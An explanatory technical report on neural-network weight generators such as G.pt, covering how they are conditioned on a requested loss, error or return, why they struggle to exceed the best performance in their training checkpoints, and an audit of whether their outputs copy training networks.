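# Asking weight generators for a loss or return better than any in their training data

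## What it means to request a level of performance from a weight generator

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a given layout, the weights determine the network's output for every input. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. For a network that sorts images into classes, people often quote the error rate instead, which is the share of images it puts in the wrong class. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, often with a record of how well the network performed at that point.

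In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a network that picks an action for each situation, such as one that steers a robot, is called a policy. One run from start to finish is an episode. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the return as the sum of the rewards during the run. "Better" therefore means higher for a return and lower for a loss or an error rate.

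A weight generator is a model whose output is the weights of another network, the generated network. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, argue that checkpoints have become a kind of data, like images or text, now that the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository, hosts over a million of them. They write the general task as sampling from p(W | A, C, R), the probability distribution of weights W given an architecture A, a task or user condition C, and a third term R that covers the training recipe and the quality of the result. Most users would set only C. Extreme requests become a problem in generators that also let the user set the quality.

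Weight generators come in two main types. A hypernetwork maps an input directly to weights, usually in one pass and without randomness. A generative model treats trained weights as data and learns a distribution over them, so each draw can give a different network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) distinguishes the types this way. G.pt, which takes a target loss as an input, is a generative model. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) adds that hypernetworks usually learn from the task itself, while generative models usually learn from a collection of checkpoints. But some hypernetworks that take a desired return as an input learn from stored networks.

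### The recipe

In an invented example, someone has 1,000 small networks that read handwritten digits, all with the same layout, saved at various stages of training. Their error rates range from 5% to about 90%, the rate a network would get by guessing blindly among the ten digits. The common recipe has three steps.

1. Collect pairs (θ, y), where θ is the full list of a network's weights and y is its measured score, here the error rate.
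2. Train a model of p(θ | y), the distribution of weights among networks with score y.
3. Supply the y you want, and run the network that comes out.

In its simplest form, the second step is ordinary supervised learning. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) train a hypernetwork G that takes a return c and outputs policy weights. They train it to match stored policies by minimising the average of (G(c) − θ*(c))², where θ*(c) is the weights of a stored policy that had return c.

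Requesting a score reverses the usual process of testing a network, which starts with the weights θ and gives one number, y. The generator has to go from y to θ, and a great many θ can give the same y. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, treat the same inversion for designs of any sort, such as proteins, and stress that the inverse map is one-to-many. The problem is worse than usual with neural networks, because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing the function. A generator that gives a single answer under a squared-error loss drifts towards the average of all the stored networks with the requested score, and as Di Ventura and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the average network has that score. One remedy is to feed the generator random noise along with the request,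 so that it can produce one of the many answers instead of an average.

Conversely, the output may hardly depend on the request, since a single number can have little effect among a network's other inputs. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) guard against this in policies that take a target return as input. They multiply an encoding of the target into every intermediate layer.

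### Hindsight labelling

The training pairs can include networks that don't meet the request they were generated for. Suppose a user requests a network with 10% error and the generated network has 40%. It fails the request, but it is still a correct example of a network with 40% error and can go into the training data under that label. Storing a network with the performance it turned out to have, as an example of how to meet a request for that performance, is called hindsight labelling. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and builds a method on it, in which a policy learns to follow commands such as "achieve this much return in this many steps". Kumar and colleagues apply the same principle when they describe actions that lead to mediocre returns as "optimal" supervision for a mediocre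 policy.

Bad networks are useful because they enlarge the collection and, more interestingly, because a spread of scores lets the generator learn how weights differ between poor networks and good ones. It could not learn this from a collection that contained only networks with 5% error. Any hope of going beyond the data depends on this contrast. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the hope with an agent that hits a ball a few times and observes how fast it goes. The agent should then be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit than any so far.

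Nothing in the training favours low error. If a generator produced a network with 10% error in response to a request for 40%, that would be a mistake, and training would correct it. Only the user steers the generator towards good performance, by choosing y. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the standard practice for policies that take a desired reward as an input, which is to set that reward to its maximum after training.

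### Requests outside the training range

But which maximum? The training range is the span of scores attached to the examples, 5% to 90% in the invented case. An out-of-range request is one that is better than the best score in that span, such as a request for 1%. (A request for 95% would also lie outside, but nobody wants one.)

Cautious users request only scores within the range of the training data. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023) notes that the best achievable score is generally unknown and proposes requesting the highest score in the dataset. Kumar and Levine call that choice naive because a good method should be able to exceed the best example. Both positions are reasonable, but the data do not determine what a generator should produce when asked for a score better than any in the dataset.

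Bayes' rule makes the gap visible:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) · p(y | θ) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the collection that has score y. At y = 20%, the formula picks out the networks with about 20% error. No network in the collection has 1% error, so at y = 1% the numerator and denominator are both zero and the expression is undefined. A trained generator will still output weights, because a neural network gives some output for any number. But the training loss is a sum over stored pairs, none of which has y = 1%, so two generators that agree from 5% to 90% have the same training loss even if they produce completely different networks at 1%.

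Theory for a related method also gives no guarantee for returns absent from the data. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) study policies that choose actions given a desired return. They bound how far a policy learned from limited data can fall short of the one that unlimited data would give. The bound grows as 1/α, where α is a minimum probability of the requested return in the data. As α goes to zero the bound becomes infinite, so it no longer guarantees anything about the policy, though this doesn't prove that the policy will fail. They also remark that a small and well-structured class of models can use low-return examples to inform its behaviour at high returns, which is the same hope as in the ball-hitting example.

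When a request falls outside the training data, the architecture and the training procedure determine the output. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network computes a function made of straight pieces and extends the outermost piece indefinitely. Suppose that one weight is 0.2 in networks with 15% error, 0.3 at 10% and 0.4 at 5%. A generator that extends this line gives 0.48 for a request of 1%. It also gives 0.6 for a request of −5%, an error rate that cannot exist. Whether 0.48 is a good value depends on whether the weights of better networks lie further along the same line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true relation is linear and the training examples are varied enough, but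 fail on most nonlinear relations. There is no particular reason to expect weights to change linearly as performance improves.

Other design choices give different results. A network built from tanh units, which level off for large inputs, tends towards a constant, unlike a ReLU network (*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, 2022). *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images often drift towards a constant too, one close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. This result applies only loosely here, because a requested score is a single number. If it did hold here, the best such guess under a squared-error loss would be the average of all 1,000 sets of weights, including those of bad networks, and that average may well be a useless network.

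The code around the model can also determine the effect of a request. When Srivastava and colleagues evaluate their policies, they cap the desired return at an estimate of the highest return the environment allows, so any request above the cap has the same effect as requesting the cap itself.

### The plot of achieved against requested value

To see how well a generator meets requests, we can plot the requested value on the horizontal axis and the achieved value on the vertical axis. The achieved value is the loss, error or return of the generated network when tested. A generator that met every request would trace the diagonal. A second line marks the best value in the training data. *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues, 2022) includes this line in its plot. This report is concerned with the part of the curve past that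 line, where the requested value is better than any in the training data.

The curve can take several shapes there. With invented figures for the digit networks, whose best training example has 5% error:

| Requested error | Achieved, if improvement continues | Achieved, if it saturates | Achieved, if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
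| 3% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 30% |

All three generators behave identically inside the training range, so good agreement there gives no warning of what follows.

In the first of these cases, the generator misses its target, producing 3% for a request of 1%, but still beats every network in the collection. Distance from the diagonal and distance from the best training value are separate measures, and a claim that a generator "extrapolates" should be based on the second. One lucky sample is not enough to support that claim. If a generator with some randomness produces a hundred networks at a request of 1%, and one reaches 4% while the rest are at 6%, the typical network does not beat the best one in the training data.

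Saturation means that the achieved value stays near the best level in the training data, no matter how much better a value the user requests. This could happen because the generator's output stops changing, or because the weights keep changing in ways that don't affect the error. The two cases look the same on the plot, so telling them apart requires inspecting the weights.

A decline can also have more than one cause. The generator may extend a trend too far, as with the weight that was right at 0.4 and wrong at 0.48, or it may fall back on some average of its training data. Performance may also improve slightly for requests just beyond the training range and collapse for those further out, so testing a single extreme request can mislead in either direction.

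The plot cannot reveal one kind of failure, because its vertical axis shows a measured score, which can differ from the performance one cares about. Suppose that whoever assembled the digit test scanned all the examples of each digit on a different machine, and that each machine left its own faint mark. A network could then reach a requested 1% error by reading the marks. Its point would lie exactly on the diagonal, far below the best training value, and the method would appear to have succeeded. But the network would be useless on envelopes from the post. Only a second test, without the marks, could distinguish it from a network that reads digits.

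The risk grows when a learned evaluator, a model trained to predict a network's performance from its weights or outputs, replaces an actual test. Kumar and Levine warn that an optimiser maximising a learned score quickly finds inputs for which the prediction is wrongly high. Their own method uses such a model partly to limit how far it goes beyond the best score in the data. It goes only as far as the evaluator's prediction for the generated design roughly agrees with the requested score. This agreement is some reassurance, but the generator and the evaluator learned from the same examples, so they could be wrong in the same way.

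### A single request and a loop

So far, the generator has been trained once on a fixed collection and then asked for 1%. Many systems instead test each generated network, add it to the data under its hindsight label, train the generator further, and make a new request. Kumar and Levine call the first setting static and the second active.

In a loop, the training range changes as generated networks are added to the collection with their true scores. Suppose the first request is for 4% error, and the twenty generated networks have errors between 4.6% and 12%. Once all twenty are added, the range begins at 4.6%, and the next request might be for 4% again or for 3.5%. After enough rounds, the collection may contain networks with 1% error, so a request for 1% is then within the training range. Adding the failures also helps, because a network that had 30% error after a request for 1% becomes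 a training example of 30%. This gives the generator some correction for its worst outputs, which a single request never provides.

How much to raise the request at each step is a matter of judgement. In *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) recommend requesting a return close to the highest so far. They reason that low requests will not help find better policies, while requests that are too high produce untrustworthy policies unlike any in the data. Srivastava and colleagues choose the requested return at random between the average return of the highest-scoring stored episodes and one standard deviation above that average.

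A loop that ends with excellent networks is weak evidence that out-of-range requests work, because noise and testing can make progress without extrapolation. Di Ventura and colleagues, for example, add random noise to the generated weights to explore. Testing many random variations of the best network so far will occasionally turn up a better one. Showing that the request itself helped would require a comparison run that is identical except that no request is better than the best score so far. It would also require knowing the best score in the collection at the time of each request. A request for 3% error is far out of range if the best so far is 5%, but within range if the best is 2.9%.

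## G.pt, a diffusion model of checkpoints that takes a target loss

In September 2022, Peebles and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley released G.pt, a weight generator that takes a requested loss, error or return as input. The G stands for generative, and .pt is a common file extension for checkpoints.

Peebles (2023) points out in *Generative Models of Images and Neural Networks* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, is no faster the hundredth time it trains the same network than the first, because it keeps nothing from earlier runs. To avoid wasting those runs, G.pt learns from the checkpoints of many finished ones. It is then meant to turn random weights into good ones in a single update, with the user specifying a target score.

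### The collection of checkpoints

Each network in the collection does one of three small tasks: classifying handwritten digits from the standard MNIST set, sorting small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, or moving a cart to keep a pole upright in the Cartpole simulation. Peebles and colleagues trained over 100,000 networks from different random starting weights and kept 200 checkpoints from each run: the untrained network, the final one, and 198 from random moments in between.

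| Task | Runs | Checkpoints | Layout of the network | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,728 | 2.1 million | two layers, 10 hidden units | 7,960 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56,840 | 11.3 million | two convolutional layers, one output layer | 5,370 |
| Cartpole | 50,026 | 10 million | three layers, 32 hidden units | 1,250 |

These are tiny networks, even by the standards of 2022. Each checkpoint comes with its scores, which are the loss and error on test images for the first two tasks and the return for Cartpole. (Using test scores as labels carries a risk of overfitting to the test images, and a later section covers the check for this on a fresh set of photographs, CIFAR-10.1.)

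Every run for a given task used the same training settings. The image networks, for instance, all trained by SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, for 25 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Peebles notes that nobody tuned these settings systematically. Networks with the same layout and better scores than any in the collection therefore probably exist, so a request for such a score might succeed.

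### Two checkpoints from one run

Where the basic recipe learns p(θ | y), G.pt learns something more specific:

p(θ* | θ, ℓ*, ℓ)

θ is a set of starting weights and ℓ is their score. θ* is the updated weights and ℓ* is the score the user requests. The code picks a run at random and then two of its checkpoints to make a training example. The earlier checkpoint supplies θ and ℓ, and the later one supplies θ* and ℓ*. The two checkpoints can be adjacent or at opposite ends of the run.

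G.pt applies hindsight labelling to checkpoints within a run. The weights saved at a loss of 0.6 serve as the training target when the input is any earlier checkpoint and the requested loss is 0.6. A run with 200 checkpoints gives 19,900 such pairs. The MNIST training data, which excludes 500 runs held out for testing, gives about 200 million.

Since both checkpoints come from one run, G.pt learns which weights ordinary training reaches from a given start. The starting weights help determine which of the many possible solutions it outputs. In a test on MNIST, changing the starting weights altered the output more than changing the random noise did.

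Because of the pairing, a target loss can be within the range of the collection but lower than any reached from a particular set of starting weights. Suppose one MNIST run ended at a loss of 0.25, while the best run in the collection ended at 0.18. No training pair goes from the first run's starting weights to a loss of 0.18, so G.pt has to generalise from other runs to get there. At test time it always starts from new random weights, so even a request for the best loss in the collection requires some generalisation.

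### Learning to remove noise

G.pt is a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many image generators. During training, the code takes the later weights θ* and mixes them with random noise ε:

θ̃ = √ᾱ_j · θ* + √(1 − ᾱ_j) · ε

The number j runs from 1 to 1,000 and sets the amount of noise. At j = 1, ᾱ_j is almost 1 and θ̃ is nearly the original weights. At j = 1,000 it is almost 0, and hardly anything but noise remains. G.pt receives θ̃ together with the starting weights, the two scores and j, and has to predict the clean weights. Training minimises the average squared difference:

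L = E ‖θ* − G(θ̃, θ, ℓ*, ℓ, j)‖²

Diffusion models for images usually predict the noise instead, but Peebles found that predicting the weights worked better here.

To generate a network, the sampler starts with pure noise in place of θ̃. G.pt predicts the clean weights, the sampler moves a small part of the way towards that prediction, and these two steps repeat with slightly less noise each time.

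Despite this squared-error loss, diffusion mostly avoids drifting towards a useless average because it takes small steps. If a weight is 0.3 in half of the suitable networks and −0.3 in the other half, the best prediction at the start, when θ̃ is pure noise, is the average, 0. Random noise soon tips the sample slightly to one side. If that side is positive, 0.3 becomes the likelier answer, so the next prediction moves towards it and the sample ends close to 0.3. Consistent with this, Peebles found that G.pt's samples landed in separate low-error regions when only the noise varied.

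G.pt is trained to minimise the squared error between the weights it generates and the stored ones. Training never runs the generated network to measure its loss, so G.pt can work with error rates and returns, which give an ordinary optimiser no usable gradient. It also means that training corrects G.pt only for producing weights that differ from the stored ones, not for missing a requested score. The two errors can differ because a small change to a sensitive weight can ruin a network, while a large change to an unimportant one has no effect. On unseen networks, the fit between requested and achieved scores sometimes improved during training while the squared error got worse.

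### The architecture and the single update

The core of G.pt is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model and blocks of weights in G.pt.

For Cartpole, each layer's weights form one token and its biases (the constants added to each unit's input) form another. Larger layers need splitting, so the MNIST model puts at most 1,000 weights in a token. The first layer of the MNIST network connects 784 pixels to 10 hidden units, so its 7,840 weights take up seven full tokens and one of 840. The input includes tokens for both the starting weights and the noisy weights, plus one token each for the two scores and the noise level.

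G.pt adds its transformer's output to the starting weights, so it learns a change to them rather than a complete network. Because the transformer's last layer is initialized to zero, an untrained G.pt returns the starting weights unchanged. This will help in interpreting its scores below.

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its function, which is a difficulty for weight generators in general, but Peebles uses the reorderings as extra training data. The ten hidden units of an MNIST network can be put in about 3.6 million orders that all give the same outputs. During training, the code shuffles the units and applies the same shuffle to the earlier and later checkpoints so that the pair still matches. Without this step, G.pt could badly overfit, doing well on networks from its training data and poorly on new ones.

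There are five G.pt models, one for each combination of task and score: Cartpole return, and loss and error for each of the two image tasks. They have between 347 million and 639 million parameters. For MNIST, the generator has roughly 47,000 parameters for every weight in the network it generates, a ratio that would be impractical for large networks.

"One-step" training means one update to the generated network. The user creates random weights, measures their score, adds the requested score and samples once, which takes 1,000 passes through the transformer. Peebles compared the result with a single step of SGD, Adam (another standard optimiser) and several relatives, and G.pt did much better on every task. This comparison favours G.pt, because one step of SGD hardly changes a network. In a longer and more informative comparison, SGD and Adam needed thousands of steps to match one update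 from G.pt, but with tuned settings and enough steps they overtook it. So better networks with the same layout existed, but G.pt did not produce them even when asked for scores at or near the best in its data.

### Prompt alignment

Within the training range, G.pt generates weights that roughly achieve the requested loss or return. Peebles plotted the achieved values against the requested ones for several sets of random starting weights and found a strong correlation on all the tasks.

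To put a number on this, he defines prompt alignment as the R² between 20 evenly spaced requests and the scores that the generated networks achieve, averaged over 128 unseen starting networks. In its usual form, with rᵢ for a requested value, aᵢ for the achieved one and r̄ for the average request,

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − rᵢ)² / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

A generator would score +1 if it met every request exactly and 0 if it always delivered the average of the requests.

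An untrained G.pt scores about −2.7 because it returns the starting weights whatever the request, so it always achieves the performance of a random network. If 20 requests are evenly spaced on a scale from 0 (the best) to 1 (a random network's performance), their average squared distance is 0.342 from 1 and 0.092 from their own mean. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first to the second, or 1 − 3.71 = −2.71.

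Peebles then trained six versions of G.pt, from 2 million to 858 million parameters. Those below 60 million largely failed on unseen networks, and alignment was still rising at the largest size. With the largest model he also varied the amount of data, from 500 runs (100,000 checkpoints) to 55,000 runs (about 11 million). Performance rose substantially up to 5 million checkpoints and then levelled off, perhaps because using the rest would require an even larger model. The highest mark on the vertical axis of these plots is 0.5, well short of a perfect +1. The 55,000 runs match the size of the CIFAR-10 collection, and he says G.pt sometimes underfits on CIFAR-10, meaning it fails to capture the full range of losses and errors even inside the data.

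The scaling curves leave open whether larger G.pt models extrapolate better, because they plot prompt alignment. This is an average over the whole range of requested losses, and it depends very little on the lowest few per cent of that range. Suppose a generator for MNIST meets every request perfectly down to a loss of 0.2, the edge of its training data, and never gets any lower. If it is tested with 20 requests spread evenly from 0 to 2.3, it misses only two of them, by 0.2 and about 0.08, so its R² is 0.995 even though it can't extrapolate at all.

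### At the edge of the range

Peebles describes good agreement inside the range of the training data, but writes that G.pt so far has only a "limited ability to extrapolate" past the best and worst values in that data. In the list of limitations at the end, he writes that the models "struggle to extrapolate to losses and errors not present in the pre-training data". The thesis repeats both remarks unchanged from the 2022 paper.

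Neither sentence distinguishes saturation from decline. The second covers losses and errors but not returns. The omission may be accidental, or it may be that higher returns could not be tested on Cartpole. The Cartpole plot runs from 0 to 500 on both axes, and 500 may be the highest return an episode can have.

The settings for one-step training are in *tasks.py*, a file in the published code that lists the value the researchers requested for each task when they wanted the best possible network. The plots mark the best training value with a line but don't give its number, and the text of the 2022 paper gives it only for the CIFAR-10 loss.

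| Model | Requested for one-step training | Best value in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole return | 500 | line on the plot only |
| MNIST loss | 0 | line on the plot only |
| MNIST error | 5% | line on the plot only |
| CIFAR-10 loss | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10 error | 35% | line on the plot only |

The researchers asked for a CIFAR-10 loss of 1.2, although the best checkpoint in the collection had a loss of 1.07. They would probably have asked for a lower loss if the generator had responded well to extreme requests, and their choice is consistent with the underfitting on that task.

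The request for an MNIST loss of 0 is the opposite case, and it is the only clearly out-of-range request with a reported result. The loss falls as a network gives more probability to the right digit. A network that spreads its guesses evenly over the ten digits has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives the right digit a geometric average probability of about 82% has a loss of 0.2. A loss of exactly 0 would require complete certainty in the right answer for every test image. No network of this kind can reach that, so 0 is certain to be better than any loss in the collection.

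Asked for a loss of 0, G.pt produced networks with an average test loss of about 0.2. It could not have reached 0, but it covered most of the distance from 2.3 and did not collapse. Whether 0.2 beats the best training example is unclear, because the lowest test loss in the training data was not published. In the diagram Peebles uses to introduce the method, the last checkpoint of an example run has a loss of 0.18 and an error of 5%. CIFAR-10 networks never got below 1.07, so if those figures come from a real network, it must be an MNIST one. In that case the lowest loss in the training data was 0.18 or lower, and the request for 0 gave something slightly worse than the best network already there, which looks like saturation. This inference rests on an illustration and a single request, and a proper test would also need the losses achieved when asking for 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

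The researchers also trained a version on only the first and last checkpoint of each run. When asked for a loss of 0, it averaged 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the full version. This may be because a generator needs to learn how weights change as the loss falls, and the reduced data contain only random and finished networks. But the reduced version also had one pair of checkpoints per run instead of 19,900, and less data usually makes a model worse. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

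Peebles says in the thesis that he generally requested a value near the best in the data, but that for some tasks a value slightly above or below it worked better. Requesting a value slightly better than the best therefore probably helped on some tasks, but only compared with requesting the best value itself. This doesn't show that the generated networks beat the best network in the data. Suppose a generator always produces networks with a loss 0.03 higher than requested, and the best loss in its training data is 0.18. A request for 0.18 gives 0.21, and a request for 0.15 gives 0.18. The lower request gives a better result because it corrects for the generator's known bias, but that result only matches the best in the data.

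### Repeating the request

The user can also run G.pt in several steps, feeding the generated weights back in as the new starting weights and repeating the request. Unlike the loops described in the previous section, this neither adds to the training data nor changes G.pt.

Peebles found only minor gains from applying G.pt repeatedly, and the best result usually came from the first update. If G.pt had learned a general way to improve a network, each repetition should help, and the loss should keep falling past the best training value. For repeated requests on CIFAR-10, the settings in *tasks.py* use easier targets, raising the loss from 1.2 to 1.4 and the error from 35% to 45%. The file contains no explanation for this. Perhaps small errors build up when G.pt works on its own output, and a modest target keeps the weights closer to those it was trained on.

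Repetition did help a great deal with new kinds of starting weights. The MNIST networks in the collection all started from random weights drawn from the same distribution. When Peebles started from weights drawn in seven other ways, a single update gave worse networks than usual, but repeating the update ten or fewer times brought the error down rapidly.

So G.pt handles unfamiliar starting weights much better than unfamiliar requests. This is probably because, even from unusual starting weights, the goal is a good MNIST network like many in its training data, and each update moves the weights closer to such networks. When the requested loss is lower than any in the data, the starting weights are ordinary, but the data contains no examples of networks that reach that loss.

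### Possible reasons for the limit

Nobody has published an experiment that isolates the cause in G.pt. What follows is inference from its design.

G.pt receives the requested loss ℓ* in a frequency-based encoding rather than as a plain number. In its standard form, this encoding consists of sin(f·ℓ*) and cos(f·ℓ*) for many frequencies f. G.pt uses 128 frequencies, up to 2¹⁴ (16,384). The low-frequency values change gradually as the loss goes from 2.3 to 0, while the highest-frequency values complete a full cycle whenever the loss changes by 0.0004.

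If the best training loss is 0.18 and the request is for 0.10, the sine of a slow wave with f = 1 falls from 0.18 to 0.10 and the cosine hardly changes. The fastest wave goes through more than 200 cycles over the same distance, so its value could be anywhere in its range. If G.pt relies on the slow waves, a request for 0.10 looks much like one for 0.18 and should produce similar weights, which would give saturation. If it relies on the fast ones, the request is a combination of values that did not occur in training, and the output could be almost anything.

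A request for a loss of exactly 0 is even more unusual, because every sine is then 0 and every cosine is 1. The achieved loss of about 0.2 suggests that this did little harm, which counts in favour of the slow waves.

The encoding rules out the endless straight-line extrapolation of a ReLU network that receives the raw number, because every encoded value stays between −1 and 1. This matters less over short distances, because a low-frequency sine is almost a straight line near zero. Training a second G.pt on the raw number and comparing the two models' curves beyond the training range would show how much the encoding contributes.

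The training runs may matter more. The image networks were trained with a learning rate that follows a cosine curve down towards zero, so by the end of a run the weights have almost stopped moving. If a generator has learned the path of such runs, continuing it a little further would barely change the weights, however low the requested loss. And since all the runs shared the same settings, the difference between a run that ended at 0.18 and one that ended at 0.20 probably comes from the random start and the order of the images, which gives a generator no trend to extend. A collection with varied learning rates and training times might behave differently, and Peebles lists the fixed settings among the limitations.

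Denoising could also keep G.pt from producing networks better than those in its training data. In the last steps of sampling, little noise remains, and the noisy weights carry much more information about the final weights than the target loss does. G.pt has learned to turn such inputs into weights like those in its training data, so these steps may pull the network back towards the range of that data even if earlier steps had begun to leave it. The researchers used a nearest-neighbour test to examine a separate question, how closely the generated networks resemble particular training checkpoints, which Zeng (2026) also examined in an audit of four weight generators.

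### The state of the evidence

All of these results date from 2022. According to a public record, Peebles and colleagues created the repository on 27 September 2022, and its last change was on 3 October 2022. It has five commits (saved sets of changes) and offers five trained models, with no newer version or later results. The 2023 thesis added no measurements at the edge of the range. The evidence from G.pt therefore covers generated networks of at most 7,960 weights, each with a fixed layout and a single task.

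Filling these gaps would take little work, because Peebles and colleagues published the trained models and all 23 million checkpoints with their scores, about 425 gigabytes in total. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could look up the five best training values, request a series of scores better than each, and plot the results.

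## Whether generated weights are new networks or copies of old ones

A generator that only reproduces its training networks can never beat the best of them. If the best training network has a loss of 0.18, asking such a generator for 0.10 will give a loss of 0.18 or higher. In *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025, published at CVPR 2026), Boya Zeng and three colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Pennsylvania checked four weight generators for copying. They concluded that all four largely reproduce or blend their training checkpoints.

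Copying is a matter of degree, because generated weights almost never match those in the training data exactly. Even a small difference can matter, since a few more steps of ordinary training change the weights only slightly but may still lower the loss. Finding out whether a generator beats its training data therefore requires testing the networks it generates. If it fails to, checking for copying can explain why.

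### The four generators

Of the four, only G.pt takes a requested value. Hyper-Representations uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses weights into a short code and expands the code back into weights. It generates a network by sampling a new code similar to those of the best 30% of its training checkpoints, which favours good networks but doesn't let the user request a particular accuracy. The audited version generates classifiers of house-number photographs.

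HyperDiffusion is a diffusion model that generates small networks, each encoding one three-dimensional shape, here an airplane. P-diff, also a diffusion model, learns from 300 checkpoints of a single image classifier. P-diff's developers trained the classifier until it stopped improving, then trained it for one more pass through the data and saved the weights at consecutive steps. In the audited setting, P-diff generates only two small layers of that classifier.

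Zeng's team asked the published G.pt model for MNIST loss for a loss of 0, as its developers had done. The audit therefore re-examines the only request with a known result that was clearly outside the training range.

### Distance to the nearest checkpoint

The auditors measured how far each generated network θ lies from each training checkpoint θ′ with the ordinary Euclidean distance,

d(θ, θ′) = √Σ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²

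and kept the smallest value. For comparison, they also measured the distance from each training checkpoint to its nearest neighbour among the others. With G.pt they allowed for every reordering of the hidden units, so that a shuffled copy would still count as a copy.

| Generator | Generated network to nearest training checkpoint | Training checkpoint to nearest other one |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 8.11 | 50.0 |
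| G.pt (MNIST) | 2.25 | 3.64 |
| HyperDiffusion | 7.03 | 109.5 |
| P-diff | 5.4 | 0.3 |

These are averages, and they are only comparable within a row because the networks differ in size. HyperDiffusion copies most clearly. About 94% of its networks lie within a distance of 10 from a training checkpoint, while no two training checkpoints are closer than 50. G.pt copies much less. Its outputs are not duplicates, though they are closer to stored networks than a freshly trained network would be. Spread evenly over the 7,960 weights of an MNIST network, its distance of 2.25 is about 0.025 per weight, compared with 0.041 between neighbouring training networks.

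The 2026 version of *Generative Modeling of Weights* adds a statistical test that ranks generated networks together with real ones left out of the generator's training data, by distance to the nearest training checkpoint. If a generator produces networks as new as the real ones, the two groups should be evenly mixed and the test score should be near 0. A strongly negative score means that the generated networks tend to be closer to the training data than the real ones are. G.pt scored −8.5, Hyper-Representations −13.6 and HyperDiffusion −30.8. HyperDiffusion's score is the lowest possible with that number of networks, because every generated network was closer to a training checkpoint than any of the real ones were.

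When prompted for a loss of 0, G.pt produced networks with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the final checkpoints in its training data. Those checkpoints include mediocre runs as well as the best ones, so the generated networks were slightly worse than an ordinary finished network. The loss of about 0.2 that Peebles reported does not by itself show whether G.pt beat its training data. The audit makes saturation the most likely answer on MNIST. It also suggests that an extreme request leads G.pt to produce weights close to those of a finished network in its training data. This remains an inference, since accuracy and loss can diverge and Zeng's team tested no other request.

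### Overlap of errors

Two networks with similar weights can still behave differently, so the auditors also compared mistakes. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of test images that two networks get wrong, their similarity is

|I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁ ∪ I₂|

the number of images that both get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Suppose each network misreads 600 digits and 400 of them are the same. Together they misread 800 different digits, so the similarity is 0.5. For each generated network, the auditors recorded the highest similarity to any training checkpoint. A low value means that the network makes new mistakes.

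Damaging a network can easily give it new mistakes, so novelty counts only if accuracy holds up. The auditors therefore added random noise to stored checkpoints until they were about as novel as the generated networks, then compared accuracies. The noisy copies of MNIST networks were often at least as accurate as the networks G.pt generated. Hyper-Representations did no better against noise than G.pt, and neither did HyperDiffusion on a comparable measure for shapes. Anyone with the stored checkpoints could get equally good and equally novel networks by adding noise, without a generator.

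The share of test images on which two networks give the same answer is a simpler measure, but it is less informative for G.pt. Its networks agree with their nearest training checkpoint on 98.2% of the images, while neighbouring training checkpoints agree with each other on 97.9%. Networks that are all about 94% accurate can disagree on only a small share of images. For Hyper-Representations, the corresponding figures are 98.5% and 75.6%, which is much stronger evidence of copying.

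### G.pt's own test

Peebles and colleagues had already tested G.pt for memorisation in 2022 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave G.pt a request and the random starting weights of a training run it had never seen, then looked for the checkpoint nearest to its output. If the nearest was one of the unseen run's own 200 checkpoints, G.pt had come close to predicting where ordinary training leads from that start. If it was one of the millions of checkpoints in the training data, G.pt had probably relied on something it had memorised. The score is the share of unseen runs for which the nearest checkpoint came from the run itself.

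The Cartpole and CIFAR-10 models scored 100% at every request. The two MNIST models scored 100% at most requests, but fell to about 15–20% at the lowest ones. Peebles and colleagues speculated that the MNIST models did worse because they had only about a fifth as many training runs.

The high scores are weak evidence of learning. The 200 checkpoints of a run include its starting weights, and an untrained G.pt returns the starting weights unchanged. Its output would be at distance zero from one of the run's own checkpoints, so it would score 100%. Requests for poor performance are similarly easy, because a network with a high loss has usually not moved far from its starting weights. The test is demanding only when the request is for good performance, and the MNIST models did badly on those requests.

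Euclidean distance can also miss copies, because a network with its hidden units reordered can be far from the original. Peebles and colleagues used this distance and mention no search over reorderings. G.pt was trained on the stored networks with their units shuffled in many ways, so it could have memorised one and output it in a new order. Some of the networks behind the 100% scores for Cartpole and CIFAR-10 could therefore be copies, though nobody has shown that any are.

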